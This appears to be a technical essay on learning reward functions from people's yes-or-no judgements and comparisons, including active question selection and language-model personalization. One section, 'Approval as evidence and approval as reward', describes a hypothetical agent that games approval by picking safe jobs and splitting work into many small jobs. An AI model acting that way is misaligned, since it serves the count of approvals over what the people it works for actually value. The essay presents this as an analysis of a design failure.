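The logistic model leaves much more probability between 3 and 4. A manager with a λ of 3.3 would value the compression at −0.6, which is close enough to zero that she could easily approve it by mistake. The model leaves less probability below 2, because a manager with a λ of 1 would value the compression at 6 and would hardly ever turn it down.

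All three models are special cases of one formula:

P("good") = ε + (1 − 2ε) / (1 + e^(−βU)),

where ε is the chance that a slip reverses the answer. The simulated teachers in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, combine both kinds of error in this way. A faithful judge has ε = 0 and an infinitely large β, the one-in-ten judge has ε = 0.1 and an infinitely large β, and the logistic judge has ε = 0.

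### Why errors can reveal size

Under the logistic model, the pattern of the manager's errors contains information about how much a job is worth to her, not only whether it is worth doing. Suppose she judges the compression on 100 separate occasions and approves 69 times. The odds of approval are 69 to 31, and the natural logarithm of 69/31 is 0.8. In the logistic model this logarithm equals βU, so with β = 1 we have

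6 − 2λ = 0.8, and λ = 2.6.

If the manager's errors depend on how close the case is, a hundred independent answers about the same job would determine λ to within about 0.2. A faithful judge would approve all 100 times, which would show only that λ is below 3. A judge who errs one time in ten, however close the case, would approve about 90 times whether her λ was 2.9 or 0.1. So the agent can estimate λ from a single job only if the manager makes the first kind of error.

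Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this for comparisons between sequences of actions. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the options. Comparisons with logistic errors and a known β also reveal the size of the differences between options, so they are less ambiguous, even though each answer is less reliable.

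Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the exact shape of the errors and on unlimited data. Kaufmann and colleagues list another curve that theorists use, in which the chance of approval rises in a straight line from 0 at U = −1 to 1 at U = 1. On that curve, the same 69 approvals would give U = 0.38 and λ = 2.81, so the agent would infer a different λ from identical answers only because it made a different assumption about mistakes. Repeating the question is also a practical problem, because a manager who has judged the compression once will probably remember what she said.

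### Strong preferences or careful judgement

The last calculation took β as known. If it isn't, 69 approvals in 100 fit λ = 2.6 with β = 1, but they also fit λ = 2.2 with β = 0.5 and λ = 2.8 with β = 2. A second job can settle the matter. If the manager approves of the move 2.7% of the time, the logarithm of those odds is −3.6, and there are two equations:

β(6 − 2λ) = 0.8 and β(12 − 6λ) = −3.6.

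Their only solution is λ = 2.6 and β = 1, and it is unique because the office model fixes the value of an hour at 1. Without that convention, the scale of the manager's utility would be a third unknown, and the agent could not separate it from her reliability however many answers it received. A manager who counts an hour as 1 and a lost document as 2.6, with a β of 2, has an 83% probability of approving the compression. So does a manager who counts them as 2 and 5.2, with a β of 1. The two would answer every question with the same probabilities because the formula contains only the product of scale and reliability. The agent could not tell from the answers whether the manager has strong preferences and judges carelessly or has mild preferences and judges carefully.

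λ survives this confounding, because it is a ratio. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a response model identifiable if unlimited answers from it would reveal a reward that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. By that standard the unknown scale does no harm.

λ is harder to learn when reliability differs from job to job. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, supposes that people have limited attention and notice some differences more easily than others. If answers to a question split evenly, the options may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that is hard to see. If every question gets the same attention, limited attention only rescales the reward. Xing proves that if attention can vary freely, any reward that agrees with the majority on each question fits the observed answers. In the office, a λ of 2.2 would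 then fit the approval rates perfectly, with a β of 0.5 for the compression and 3 for the move. Any other λ between 2 and 3 would fit equally well, so the agent would know no more than it would have learned from a faithful judge's three answers. If the manager may also have a bias toward yes or no that varies from job to job, every λ fits. More answers of the same kind don't help, and a Bayesian agent would keep whatever preference among these explanations it started with.

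Xing looked for signs of uneven reliability in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two language models replied better. If each model had a single score and voters gave every pair the same attention, the log-odds of A beating B plus the log-odds of B beating C would equal the log-odds of A beating C. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, 4.2% of the variation did not fit this rule, while chance alone would produce 2.5% on average. The difference is small, and pooling votes from different people and topics could also have caused it.

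One way to measure a person's reliability is to tell her which values to apply. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), people first give feedback according to a reward the researchers specify, and the researchers find the β that makes this feedback most probable. The office manager could judge some jobs as if losing a document were as bad as losing exactly 3 hours, and her mistakes would show how reliable she is. The method assumes that she is just as reliable when she applies her own values, which may be harder than applying a given number.

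### Several weights

Suppose the agent's jobs can also interrupt people, and the manager would give up half an hour of savings to avoid one interruption. The utility is now

U = b − λ₁h₁ − λ₂h₂,

where h₁ is the number of lost documents, h₂ is the number of interruptions, and the true weights are 2.6 and 0.5. The agent begins with both weights uniform between 0 and 8. Its belief covers a square with an area of 64, and each point in the square is a pair of weights.

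A job that saves 6 hours, loses 2 documents and interrupts one person is worth 0.3 to the manager. If she never errs, her "good" means that 2λ₁ + λ₂ is below 6. This cuts the square along a straight line and leaves a triangle with an area of 9. Her "bad" on the move, which interrupts nobody, means that λ₁ is above 2 and leaves a smaller triangle with an area of 1. Together, the two answers removed 63/64 of the belief and provided six bits of information. This is unusually high because both answers were surprising. Mirenzi and Admoni note that a learner who picks its own questions can't expect more than one bit per answer on average.

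The first answer also made the two weights depend on each other in the agent's belief. If a lost document is as bad as losing nearly 3 hours, an interruption must hardly matter, because the job was still worth doing. The agent cannot represent this with a separate interval for each weight.

With three weights, each answer cuts the space of possible weights with a plane, and the agent keeps the half-space on one side. With more weights, the cut is a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) describes a robot that learns the weights of features, such as those of a driving style, from comparisons. Each comparison's plane passes through the point where all weights are zero, and the weight vector's length is limited to at most 1 to limit the scale. If the judge can err, the agent can't entirely rule out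 the side that contradicts the answer. A constant error rate lowers that side's probability, while logistic errors make the probability change gradually across the plane instead of abruptly. Mirenzi and Admoni show that the number of bits needed for an accurate belief grows in proportion to the number of weights.

### Sampling from the posterior

With one weight, the agent can update a long list of candidate values by multiplication. This quickly becomes impossible with more, since a hundred candidates for each of ten weights would make 100¹⁰ combinations. Researchers therefore usually represent the posterior by a sample of weight vectors. A common way of drawing the sample is the Metropolis algorithm:

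1. Start at some vector of weights.
2. Propose another vector at random.
3. If the posterior is higher there, move to it. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the new height divided by the old one, and otherwise stay.
4. Record the current position and return to step 2.

In the one-weight case with logistic errors, the posterior after the three answers is 30% as high at λ = 3.5 as at 2.5. The algorithm therefore accepts 30% of proposed moves from 2.5 to 3.5 and every proposed move back. In the long run, it visits each region in proportion to that region's probability. It needs only ratios of posterior heights, so the agent never calculates the denominator in Bayes' rule, which is hard to compute when there are many weights.

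In *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2024), the algorithm starts from the previous round's estimate, discards the first steps, and then records its position only at intervals, because neighbouring positions resemble each other. Bıyık and Sadigh used 1,000 samples and sped up the calculation by replacing the logistic curve with a simpler one. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) also starts from a uniform belief and samples in much the same way.

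Mirenzi and Admoni instead use a particle filter, which keeps a fixed set of weight vectors and lowers the probability of those that are inconsistent with an answer.

Neural reward models have far more parameters than this, which makes sampling slow. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, found that even sampling only the last layer of a small network took over a thousand steps for each new answer. Their alternative restricts the belief to 200 directions in which the network's parameters can vary, and approximates it with a bell-shaped distribution. Each update needs only the latest answer, whereas the other methods they tried went back over all the earlier ones. Over 12 simulated control tasks with 60 answers each, it ran more than 40 times as fast as last-layer sampling and predicted unseen answers at least as well as the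 four alternatives they tested. These tests favor the method because the answers came from a simulated judge with the logistic errors it assumes. A bell-shaped belief also has only one peak, so it cannot represent two separate sets of weights that both fit the answers well, which can happen when the people answering disagree. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models as large as those behind chatbots.

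### How much the starting belief matters

The probabilities that a uniform belief assigns to λ depend on how the agent describes the unknown. The agent can use two weights, one for an hour and one for a document, which form a vector whose direction determines λ. A belief that is uniform over the possible directions, as a uniform belief over Bıyık and Sadigh's weight vectors is, gives a 50% chance that λ is below 1, while a uniform belief over values of λ from 0 to 8 gives a 12.5% chance.

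Suppose the manager never errs. After her first answer, the posterior mean is 2 for an agent that started with the even spread over values and 1.07 for one that started with the even spread over directions. After the second answer the means are 3 and 2.80, and after the third they are 2.50 and 2.44. The difference nearly disappears because the remaining interval is so short that the shape of the belief inside it hardly matters.

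The difference can last much longer if the manager makes mistakes. Suppose the manager errs one time in ten, and an agent starts with a deliberately wide prior, with λ uniform between 0 and 100. After the same three answers, it still assigns 47% probability to values above 4, because it started with 96% there and three fallible answers could reduce those odds only by a limited factor. Its posterior mean is 25.7, compared with 2.46 for the agent that started with 0 to 8. If it acted on that mean, it would turn down nearly every job that might lose a document. Two more approvals at a ratio of 4 would bring its mean down to 2.87 and the other agent's to 2.34.

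A starting belief can also be too narrow. An agent that considers only the whole numbers from 1 to 5 can never settle on 2.6. If λ were 9, an agent whose starting belief covered only 0 to 8 would concentrate its probability near 8, with none above it.

An agent can base its starting belief on other evidence instead of choosing it arbitrarily. Bıyık's robots first watch a person demonstrate the task, then ask questions to refine the resulting belief. In three simulated tasks, even one demonstration made the robot's belief approach the true weights significantly faster. Demonstrations are often clumsy, so Bıyık's formula gives them a separate reliability coefficient. If this is set too high, the robot will start out confident in the wrong weights. The office agent could start from the manager's past decisions about which files to risk, provided that she, not the previous software, made them.

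## Which cases reveal the weight and which do not

After three answers from a manager who never errs, the agent in the second office has narrowed λ to between 2 and 3. Suppose it now proposes a job that saves 10 hours and loses one document. The break-even ratio is 10, so a manager with any λ in that range would approve. Her approval multiplies the probability of every remaining value by 1, which leaves the agent's belief unchanged. A "bad" on a job with a ratio of 1 would also leave it unchanged. Only a job with a ratio between 2 and 3 can change the belief, because she would answer "good" under some of the remaining values and "bad" under others.

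The manager's mistakes make little difference here. If the manager errs one time in ten, the agent responds to an approval by multiplying the probability of every remaining value of λ by 0.9, and rescaling cancels the change. With logistic errors, the chance of approval varies slightly with λ, but for this job it is above 99.9% at every remaining value, so an approval hardly changes the agent's belief.

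The less sure the agent is of an error-free judge's answer, the more it can expect to learn from it. A question yields one bit on average if the agent gives "good" a 50% chance, 0.47 bits at 90%, and 0.08 bits at 99%. At 99%, a "bad" would be very informative, but the agent expects only one in a hundred such questions.

### Inverse decision theory

In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) worked out when a person's decisions reveal the trade-off behind them. They used inverse decision theory, a method for inferring from someone's choices how bad that person considers different mistakes. Earlier researchers had proposed the method for medical decisions but had not analyzed it statistically.

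The running example is an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The evidence gives a probability q that the patient is having one. The loss is c for treating a patient who isn't having a heart attack, 1 − c for failing to treat one who is, and zero for a correct decision. Only the relative size of the losses from the two mistakes affects the best decision, so any set of four losses, one for each combination of decision and truth, reduces to a single c between 0 and 1, as long as being right is always better than being wrong.

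The expected cost of treating is (1 − q)c, and the expected cost of not treating is q(1 − c). Treating is at least as good when

(1 − q)c ≤ q(1 − c), so q ≥ c.

The doctor should therefore act when the probability is at least c. The higher c is, the more the doctor worries about unnecessary treatment relative to missed heart attacks.

The office manager faces the same kind of decision when she finds a file that may be a duplicate. Deleting a duplicate saves an hour, and deleting the only copy loses a document. If the file is a duplicate with probability q, deleting it brings an expected benefit of q hours and an expected harm of 1 − q documents, which gives a break-even ratio of q/(1 − q). At her threshold, q equals c and the ratio equals λ, so

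λ = c/(1 − c).

With a λ of 2.6, her c is 2.6/3.6, or about 0.72, so she deletes a file when she is at least 72% sure it is a duplicate.

If she always knows whether a file is a duplicate, q is always 0 or 1, and she deletes the duplicates and keeps the rest, whatever her λ. A manager with a c of 0.2 and one with a c of 0.8 would make identical decisions, and no estimate can be close to both values. Laidlaw and Russell prove that in this case, for any margin of error below 1/4, every method misses some value of c by at least that margin at least half the time, however many decisions it observes. In their terms, c is identifiable (enough data would determine it) only if some decisions are uncertain.

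The manager's verdicts can reveal λ without any uncertainty if a single job has both a benefit and a harm. In the earlier examples, compressing the old files was certain to save six hours and certain to lose two documents. Verdicts on deleting a known duplicate or a known original don't reveal λ, because the first only has a benefit and the second only does harm. Uncertainty about whether a file is a duplicate helps because it makes both a benefit and a harm possible in the same choice.

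### How many observed verdicts are enough

Let ε be the error in c that an observer is willing to accept, and δ the acceptable chance of a larger error. Let p_c be the density of cases near the threshold, so that at least a share p_c × ε of all cases have a q within ε above c, and at least as many have a q within ε below it. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer who picks any value of c that fits all the decisions will be within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

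m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions, where log is the natural logarithm.

The proof bounds the chance that the observer misses either of two narrow strips of cases, one above the threshold and one below. Once the observer has seen a case in each strip, the estimate is certain to be close enough. The chance that m cases all miss the upper strip is at most (1 − p_c ε)^m, which is less than e^(−m p_c ε). When m is as large as the formula requires, this is at most δ/2. The same holds for the lower strip, so the chance of missing either is at most δ.

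The argument works for any threshold, including one on break-even ratios. Suppose the agent watches the manager judge jobs whose ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 8, which makes the density 1/8. To locate λ within 0.1 at 95% confidence, it needs log(40)/(0.125 × 0.1), or about 300 verdicts. The agent could have predicted most of these after the first few, because they are for jobs with ratios far from 2.6. If it estimates λ as the midpoint of the values that still fit the verdicts, instead of any one of them, it needs about 120.

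Laidlaw and Russell also prove a lower bound. With fewer than log(1/(2δ))/(8 p_c ε) decisions, every method has some decision problem of the same density on which its error is at least ε with probability above δ. With the office numbers, this bound is about 23 verdicts. The two bounds are far apart here, but they differ only by a roughly constant factor. In both, the number of verdicts doubles when either the error or the share of cases near the threshold is halved.

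### Judges who ignore some of the evidence

A doctor in a hurry may go by blood pressure and heart rate and ignore everything else. Laidlaw and Russell treat such a person as making the best possible decisions with limited evidence.

Suppose the manager judges files only by their names. Duplicates make up 80% of the files with "copy" in the name and 40% of the others. Since her threshold is 72%, she deletes every file with "copy" in the name and keeps the rest. The agent also compares the files' contents. It sees her delete a file that it estimates has a 10% chance of being a duplicate, which would imply a λ of at most 0.11, and keep one that it estimates has a 95% chance, which would imply at least 19. No λ fits both decisions. If the agent knows that she looks only at names, it can use 80% and 40% instead and correctly conclude that λ is between 0.67 and 4.

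Laidlaw and Russell prove that the bound of log(2/δ)/(p_c ε) still holds when the observer knows which evidence the judge uses and recalculates the probabilities from it. If the observer doesn't know, it has to learn this from the same decisions. Their bound then grows with 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many decisions, and they show that this growth is unavoidable for some problems. If the judge uses only a few of the available pieces of evidence, the number of decisions needed grows only with the logarithm of the total number of pieces.

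Sometimes even unlimited data can't identify c. Laidlaw and Russell construct an example in which a judge who looks at one piece of evidence and has a c of 0.4 (λ = 0.67) makes exactly the same decisions as a judge who looks at another piece and has a c of 0.6 (λ = 1.5). They exclude such cases with a technical condition on how the possible decision rules diverge. They also show that assuming only that the judge is close to optimal can leave c unidentifiable, however much data there is.

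The positive results all assume that the observer knows how probable each outcome is given the evidence, and that the judge minimises expected loss. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that observers rarely know these probabilities in practice, and that real judges may not minimise expected loss.

### Asking instead of watching

An agent that chooses its own questions can learn λ much faster by always proposing a job whose ratio is in the middle of the remaining range, so that each answer halves the range. The manager's first three answers began this process and left λ between 2 and 3, and three more questions finish the task.

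| Hours saved (b) | Documents lost (h) | Break-even ratio | Worth at λ = 2.6 | Answer | Range left for λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.2 | bad | 2.5 to 3 |
| 11 | 4 | 2.75 | 0.6 | good | 2.5 to 2.75 |
| 21 | 8 | 2.625 | 0.2 | good | 2.5 to 2.625 |

The midpoint of the last range is 2.5625, which is certain to be within 0.1 of λ. Six well-chosen questions located λ about as precisely as 300 observed verdicts would. Ten times the precision would take three or four more questions but ten times as many observed verdicts.

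Watching still has advantages over asking. Laidlaw and Russell point out that questioning people is often impossible, and that someone may judge a described situation differently from one they face. The office may also have no job that saves 21 hours and loses 8 documents, in which case the agent has to ask about an imaginary one.

The table also shows that halving makes the questions harder for the manager, because the jobs tend to be worth close to nothing as the questions close in on λ. If she made logistic errors with β = 1, she would get the question at a ratio of 2.5 right only 55% of the time. Laidlaw and Russell conclude that there is a trade-off between how easy a decision is for the person and how much it reveals.

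### Halving when answers may be wrong

One remedy is to ask each question several times and accept the majority answer. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) gives a bound on the number of repeats needed. For six questions, a 10% error rate and 95% confidence, the bound is 30 repeats per question. This is cautious, and a direct calculation shows that five repeats per question, or 30 questions in total, are about enough. But repeating questions helps little if the manager remembers her first answer.

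Another method varies the questions. The agent asks about the median of its belief, the point with half the probability on each side, and then updates by Bayes' rule. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) traces this method to Horstein, who studied how to send a number over an unreliable line. If the manager errs one time in ten, the agent starts at a ratio of 4 as before. After she answers "good", 10% of the probability remains above 4, so the next question is at 2.22 instead of 2. If she answers "bad" at 2.22, the next question is at 3.21. The agent can recover from an early mistake because it never rules out either half.

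Later researchers proved that this method minimises the entropy of the posterior, which measures in bits how uncertain the agent still is, and that the expected error shrinks exponentially with the number of questions. When the judge errs one time in ten, each answer yields 0.53 bits instead of one. The six bits that took six questions without errors then take about eleven on average, still far fewer than the number of verdicts an observer needs.

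### Volume removal and information gain

With several weights, there is no single middle value to ask about, so the agent needs a way to score possible questions. Researchers in robotics have mainly used two. Volume removal scores a question by how much of its belief the agent expects to cut away before rescaling. If the agent gives "good" a probability of p, the score is

1 − p² − (1 − p)²,

which is highest at p = 1/2. With an error-free judge, this leads to halving.

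Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in this score when people make mistakes, which they describe in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. An answer can be unpredictable because the agent doesn't know the weights, or because the person can't tell the options apart. If a robot shows someone two identical movements, both answers are equally likely, so the question gets the highest possible score even though the answer reveals nothing about the weights.

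Information gain corrects this by subtracting the person's own uncertainty:

information gain = agent's uncertainty about the answer − expected uncertainty of a person who knows the weights.

Both terms are entropies, and the result is the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about the weights. Suppose the agent's belief is uniform between 2 and 3 and the manager makes logistic errors with β = 1. The agent considers three proposals.

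| Hours saved (b) | Documents lost (h) | Chance of "good" | Volume removal score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 20 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.76 |

Volume removal scores them equally. Information gain is highest for the largest job, which has the same break-even ratio as the job that saves 5 hours but a gain or loss ten times as large. The manager will therefore usually be sure of her answer, while the agent can't predict it. So a question can be both easy and informative, which weakens the trade-off that Laidlaw and Russell describe. This holds only if her errors depend on the absolute size of U. If she found a ratio of 2.5 equally hard to judge at any scale, the larger job would be no better.

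Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores in experiments with people. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a physical robot arm. Everyone got 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. In all three tasks, people rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier. In the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and preferred the behaviour produced by the weights learned with information gain.

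The groups were small. The researchers also had participants rank the features first to encourage consistent answers, which may have made people behave more like the model than they otherwise would. In simulations, where the true weights were known, using information gain also led to faster learning in all four tasks.

Choosing questions one at a time can be slow. In an earlier experiment with volume removal, people complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each question. Biyik and colleagues speed this up by choosing questions in batches. The questions in a batch must differ from one another as well as be informative. Suppose the manager never errs and λ is between 2 and 3. Two questions at a ratio of 2.5 yield one bit in total, because the second repeats the first. Questions at 2.33 and 2.67 yield 1.58 bits, while two questions chosen one at a time would yield two bits.

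Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that choosing questions by information gain can also lead an agent to ask about differences that don't matter. When the second office's agent had to choose between the search index, the compression and the move, every λ above 2 led to the search index. Once the agent knows that λ is between 2 and 3, more precision is useless for that choice, but an agent using information gain would still ask. Their method lets the designer define when two rewards count as equivalent, for example when they rank options in the same order. It then selects questions that make the remaining candidates agree in that sense. It did up to 85% better than information gain at learning rewards that transfer to new settings.

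But the designer has to anticipate those settings. For example, the job that saves 14 hours and loses 5 documents ties with the search index when λ is 2.4, so believing that λ is between 2 and 3 would no longer settle the choice.

The person answering also needs to notice what the question is about. Merker and colleagues therefore give each comparison an explanation that directs the person's attention to the features the robot is unsure of. In their user study, aiming questions at those features and adding explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective.

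### Learning one user's weights for a language model

The same methods can adapt a chatbot to a single person. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) report in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that 10 to 20 questions are enough to determine a user's weights. They model each user's reward as a weighted sum of base reward functions that all users share. A neural network first learns the base functions from many people's comparisons of the same answers. For a new user, only the weights are unknown, and the system asks about the pair of answers for which its prediction is most uncertain.

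In a test of this method, 28 volunteers each compared 30 pairs of answers. The system learned each volunteer's weights from the first 15 comparisons. In the other 15, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was a version of it adapted to those weights. The volunteers chose the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). In a separate comparison of methods on existing data, 15 selected questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

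The figure of 10 to 20 doesn't include the preferences needed to learn the base functions. For the volunteer study, these functions came from a dataset of 84 users simulated by language models, with 100 preferences each. Most of the other experiments also used simulated answers, because few datasets contain many people's opinions on the same pairs. The volunteer study compared adapted answers with the default, not with answers adapted to someone else, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from each person's own weights.

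A successful prediction also doesn't reveal an exchange rate like λ. Shenfeld and colleagues note that the weights and base functions aren't unique. One can mix the base functions and adjust the weights to compensate without changing any prediction. Their system can therefore learn which answer someone would prefer without learning how much helpfulness that person would give up for safety.

*Active Preference-based Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) avoids this by naming the objectives in advance. For a chatbot, these are harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, which existing reward models score. The method assumes a constant error rate of 30% and looks for questions that split the belief as evenly as possible.

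The researchers tested the method on a simulated user with weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The table shows how often the learned weights predicted the wrong preference.

| Answers | Chosen questions, no errors | Random questions, no errors | Chosen questions, about 10% errors | Random questions, about 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% | 4.3% | 4.0% | 11.0% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
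| 100 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Twenty chosen questions are nearly enough if the user never answers wrongly, but if some answers are wrong, going from 10 questions to 20 helps only a little. On a summarisation task where about 20% of the answers were wrong, the method still mispredicted 5.8% of preferences after 20 answers.

Oh and colleagues also found that good questions don't make up for a bad response model. When they assumed logistic errors but the simulated user made none, random questions left the estimate stuck even after 100 answers. We can see why in the office example, where a "good" at a ratio of 4 favours a λ of 0 over a λ of 3.9 under logistic errors, because the job would be worth more at 0. An agent that always adopts the single most probable value can therefore drift to an extreme. Oh and colleagues' method also assumes that a user's weights stay the same in every context,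 though they acknowledge that real preferences may shift.

### Training data without close cases

Developers often train a reward model on judgements that people have already made, so the questions are fixed in advance. Suppose the office has a thousand error-free verdicts, all on jobs with a ratio either below 1, which the manager turned down, or above 6, which the manager approved. Every λ between 1 and 6 fits all of these verdicts, and ten thousand more of the same kind would not narrow the range.

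Testing the model on verdicts held back from training wouldn't reveal the problem either. A model with a λ of 1.5 and one with a λ of 5 would both predict all of them correctly. But if moving everything to a new drive saves 12 hours and loses 6 documents, the first model would value the move at 3 and the second at −18. The manager's answers fit both weights equally well, so the one a model learns depends on its starting point and the details of the training.

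A few close cases help locate λ, but progress is slow if they arrive by chance. If 1% of the verdicts were on jobs with ratios spread evenly between 1 and 6, the density near λ would be 0.002. Laidlaw and Russell's bound implies that locating λ within 0.1 at 95% confidence would then take about 18,000 verdicts, about 180 of them on jobs with ratios between 1 and 6.

Cleaning the data can make this worse. Developers may want to discard examples on which raters disagree or hesitate, because those labels are the least reliable. But if people hesitate mostly near break-even, this removes the examples that would have narrowed down the weight. To find replacements, a developer can look for cases where the weights that still fit the data imply different answers. For the office record, any job with a ratio between 1 and 6 would work, and one near 3.5 would halve the range.

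## What yes-or-no answers leave out

With enough well-chosen questions, the office agent can find its manager's λ and then calculate what any job is worth to her, even though she never tells it how good or bad a job is. This works because the agent treats her answers as evidence about U. If an agent instead treats a "good" as the reward itself and tries to collect as many as possible, it has a different goal, which learning more about λ doesn't correct.

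### Approval as evidence and approval as reward

Suppose the agent's belief about λ is uniform between 0 and 8, the manager never errs, and the agent can do one of two jobs.

| Job | Hours saved (b) | Documents lost (h) | Chance of approval | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reorganise the archive | 20 | 3 | 5/6 | 8 |

The reorganisation breaks even at λ = 20/3 (about 6.67), and the agent assigns a probability of 5/6 to λ being lower. The average λ is 4, so the reorganisation's expected U is 20 − 3 × 4 = 8, and an agent that maximises expected U reorganises the archive. An agent that earns a point for each approval deletes the temporary files instead, because that is certain to be approved.

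If the agent then learns that λ is 2.6, the reorganisation is worth 12.2 and the human is certain to approve either job. The agent that collects approvals now has no reason to prefer one over the other. It would also gain by splitting its work, since six jobs that save an hour each earn six approvals, while one job that saves six hours earns one.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) draws on a result from voting theory that the number of votes tracks total utility if the chance of a vote rises in a straight line with utility. Counting approvals would then be safe. Suppose the manager approved with probability 1/2 + U/40. The temporary files would get approval 52.5% of the time and the reorganisation 70% of the time, so the agent would choose correctly. Realistic response curves, however, flatten out. With logistic errors and β = 1, the manager would approve of the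 temporary files 73% of the time and of the reorganisation 83% of the time, so the agent would still choose correctly between them. But a harmless job that saved two hours would get 88% and wrongly beat the reorganisation.

Han and colleagues' heart-emoji reward scores a response by its predicted chance of getting a heart, and OpenAI's GPT-4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up ratings. A Bradley–Terry reward model comes closer to using answers as evidence of utility. Its scores come from the log-odds of a preference, which don't flatten out as the probability nears 0 or 1, but they measure utility only if the errors in people's judgments follow a logistic distribution.

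### Comparisons within a prompt

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that the assumption is a poor one and that comparisons alone can't replace it. A language model answers many kinds of prompt, and training that improves some answers makes others worse. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples through a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. By the end, 27% of the examples had got worse, and nothing in the data showed which of these trade-offs were worth making.

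Their theorem states that no algorithm that learns only which of two answers to the same prompt is better can always select the best available model. The proof needs two models and two prompts:

1. Model 1 gives the better answer to prompt 1, and model 2 gives the better answer to prompt 2.
2. One possible developer cares more about prompt 1 and so prefers model 1. Another cares more about prompt 2 and prefers model 2.
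3. Both developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so they produce identical data.
4. The algorithm therefore selects the same model for both, and one of them gets the wrong one.

In one example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error while the other slightly improves the answers to two other prompts. The second model wins two comparisons out of three. If the correction is worth 100 and the improvements 0.2 each, the first model is far better, but the comparisons would look the same if the correction were worth 0.1. Collecting more comparisons of this kind doesn't help. The problem arises even without disagreement between people, because the theorem concerns the preferences of a single developer.

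Bradley–Terry can tell large improvements from small ones only if people choose the large ones more consistently. Whitfill and Slocum argue that nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone would prefer one without dangerous medical advice, so the two improvements would get almost the same score. Also, most datasets compare any given pair only once, which isn't enough to measure how consistently people would choose.

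### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people for the most they would pay to get the better answer rather than the worse one. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 of these judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. Each judgement took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. Nobody actually paid, and some labellers gave amounts relative to a reference improvement rather than in money. The researchers divided each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale.

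They then trained one model to reproduce these amounts and another to reproduce only the choices, using ordinary DPO. On judgements held back from training, the first model's squared error in predicting the amounts was 55.92% lower than the second's. This is evidence that the amounts aren't pure noise and that Bradley–Terry doesn't recover them. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because only the first model had trained on amounts, so some of its advantage may come from having learned how large they usually are.

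Other tests looked at the resulting choices and models.

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the model the labeller prefers (401 cases) | 83.29% | 90.27% |
| The same, where the two methods disagree (48 cases) | 33.33% | 91.67% |
| Ranks the preferred answer first | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
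| The same, for differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.80% | 5.9% |

The first two rows test the theorem most directly. Labellers judged answers to three prompts, then chose between two models that differed only on those prompts. The amounts they gave predicted that choice better than their comparisons did, and the overall difference was statistically significant. The other rows come from training a real language model and have no significance tests. Training on amounts barely changed how many comparisons the model got right, but the model got more of the valuable ones right and did worse on style. The Arena-Hard result rose by more than half, but both models still lost to GPT-4 more than 90% of the time.

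Economists have long disagreed about how far to trust the amounts people say they would pay. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a review of 50 papers, found that hypothetical amounts were on average 3.2 times greater than actual ones. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which pooled 87 studies, put the factor at two. If a labeller exaggerates every amount by the same factor, dividing the amounts by their standard deviation removes the exaggeration. But if labellers exaggerate the value of safety and not that of clear wording, the estimated trade-off between the two will be wrong.

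A more serious objection is that people often name similar amounts for small and large benefits. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, calls such problems probably the most intractable, and believes that respondents are often "inventing their answers on the fly". The OECD notes that other economists have published detailed counterarguments. The amounts people name also depend on whether they are asked about getting something or giving it up. Rotteveel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people demanded 3.28 times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. So a labeller might value a better answer much more when losing it than when gaining it.

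Whitfill and Slocum's method requires labellers to give ten times the amount for an improvement that matters ten times as much, so it would be less accurate if they were insensitive to size than if they exaggerated amounts in general. In 401 cases, the amounts did predict the labellers' own choices between models, which is somewhat reassuring, though only over three prompts at a time.

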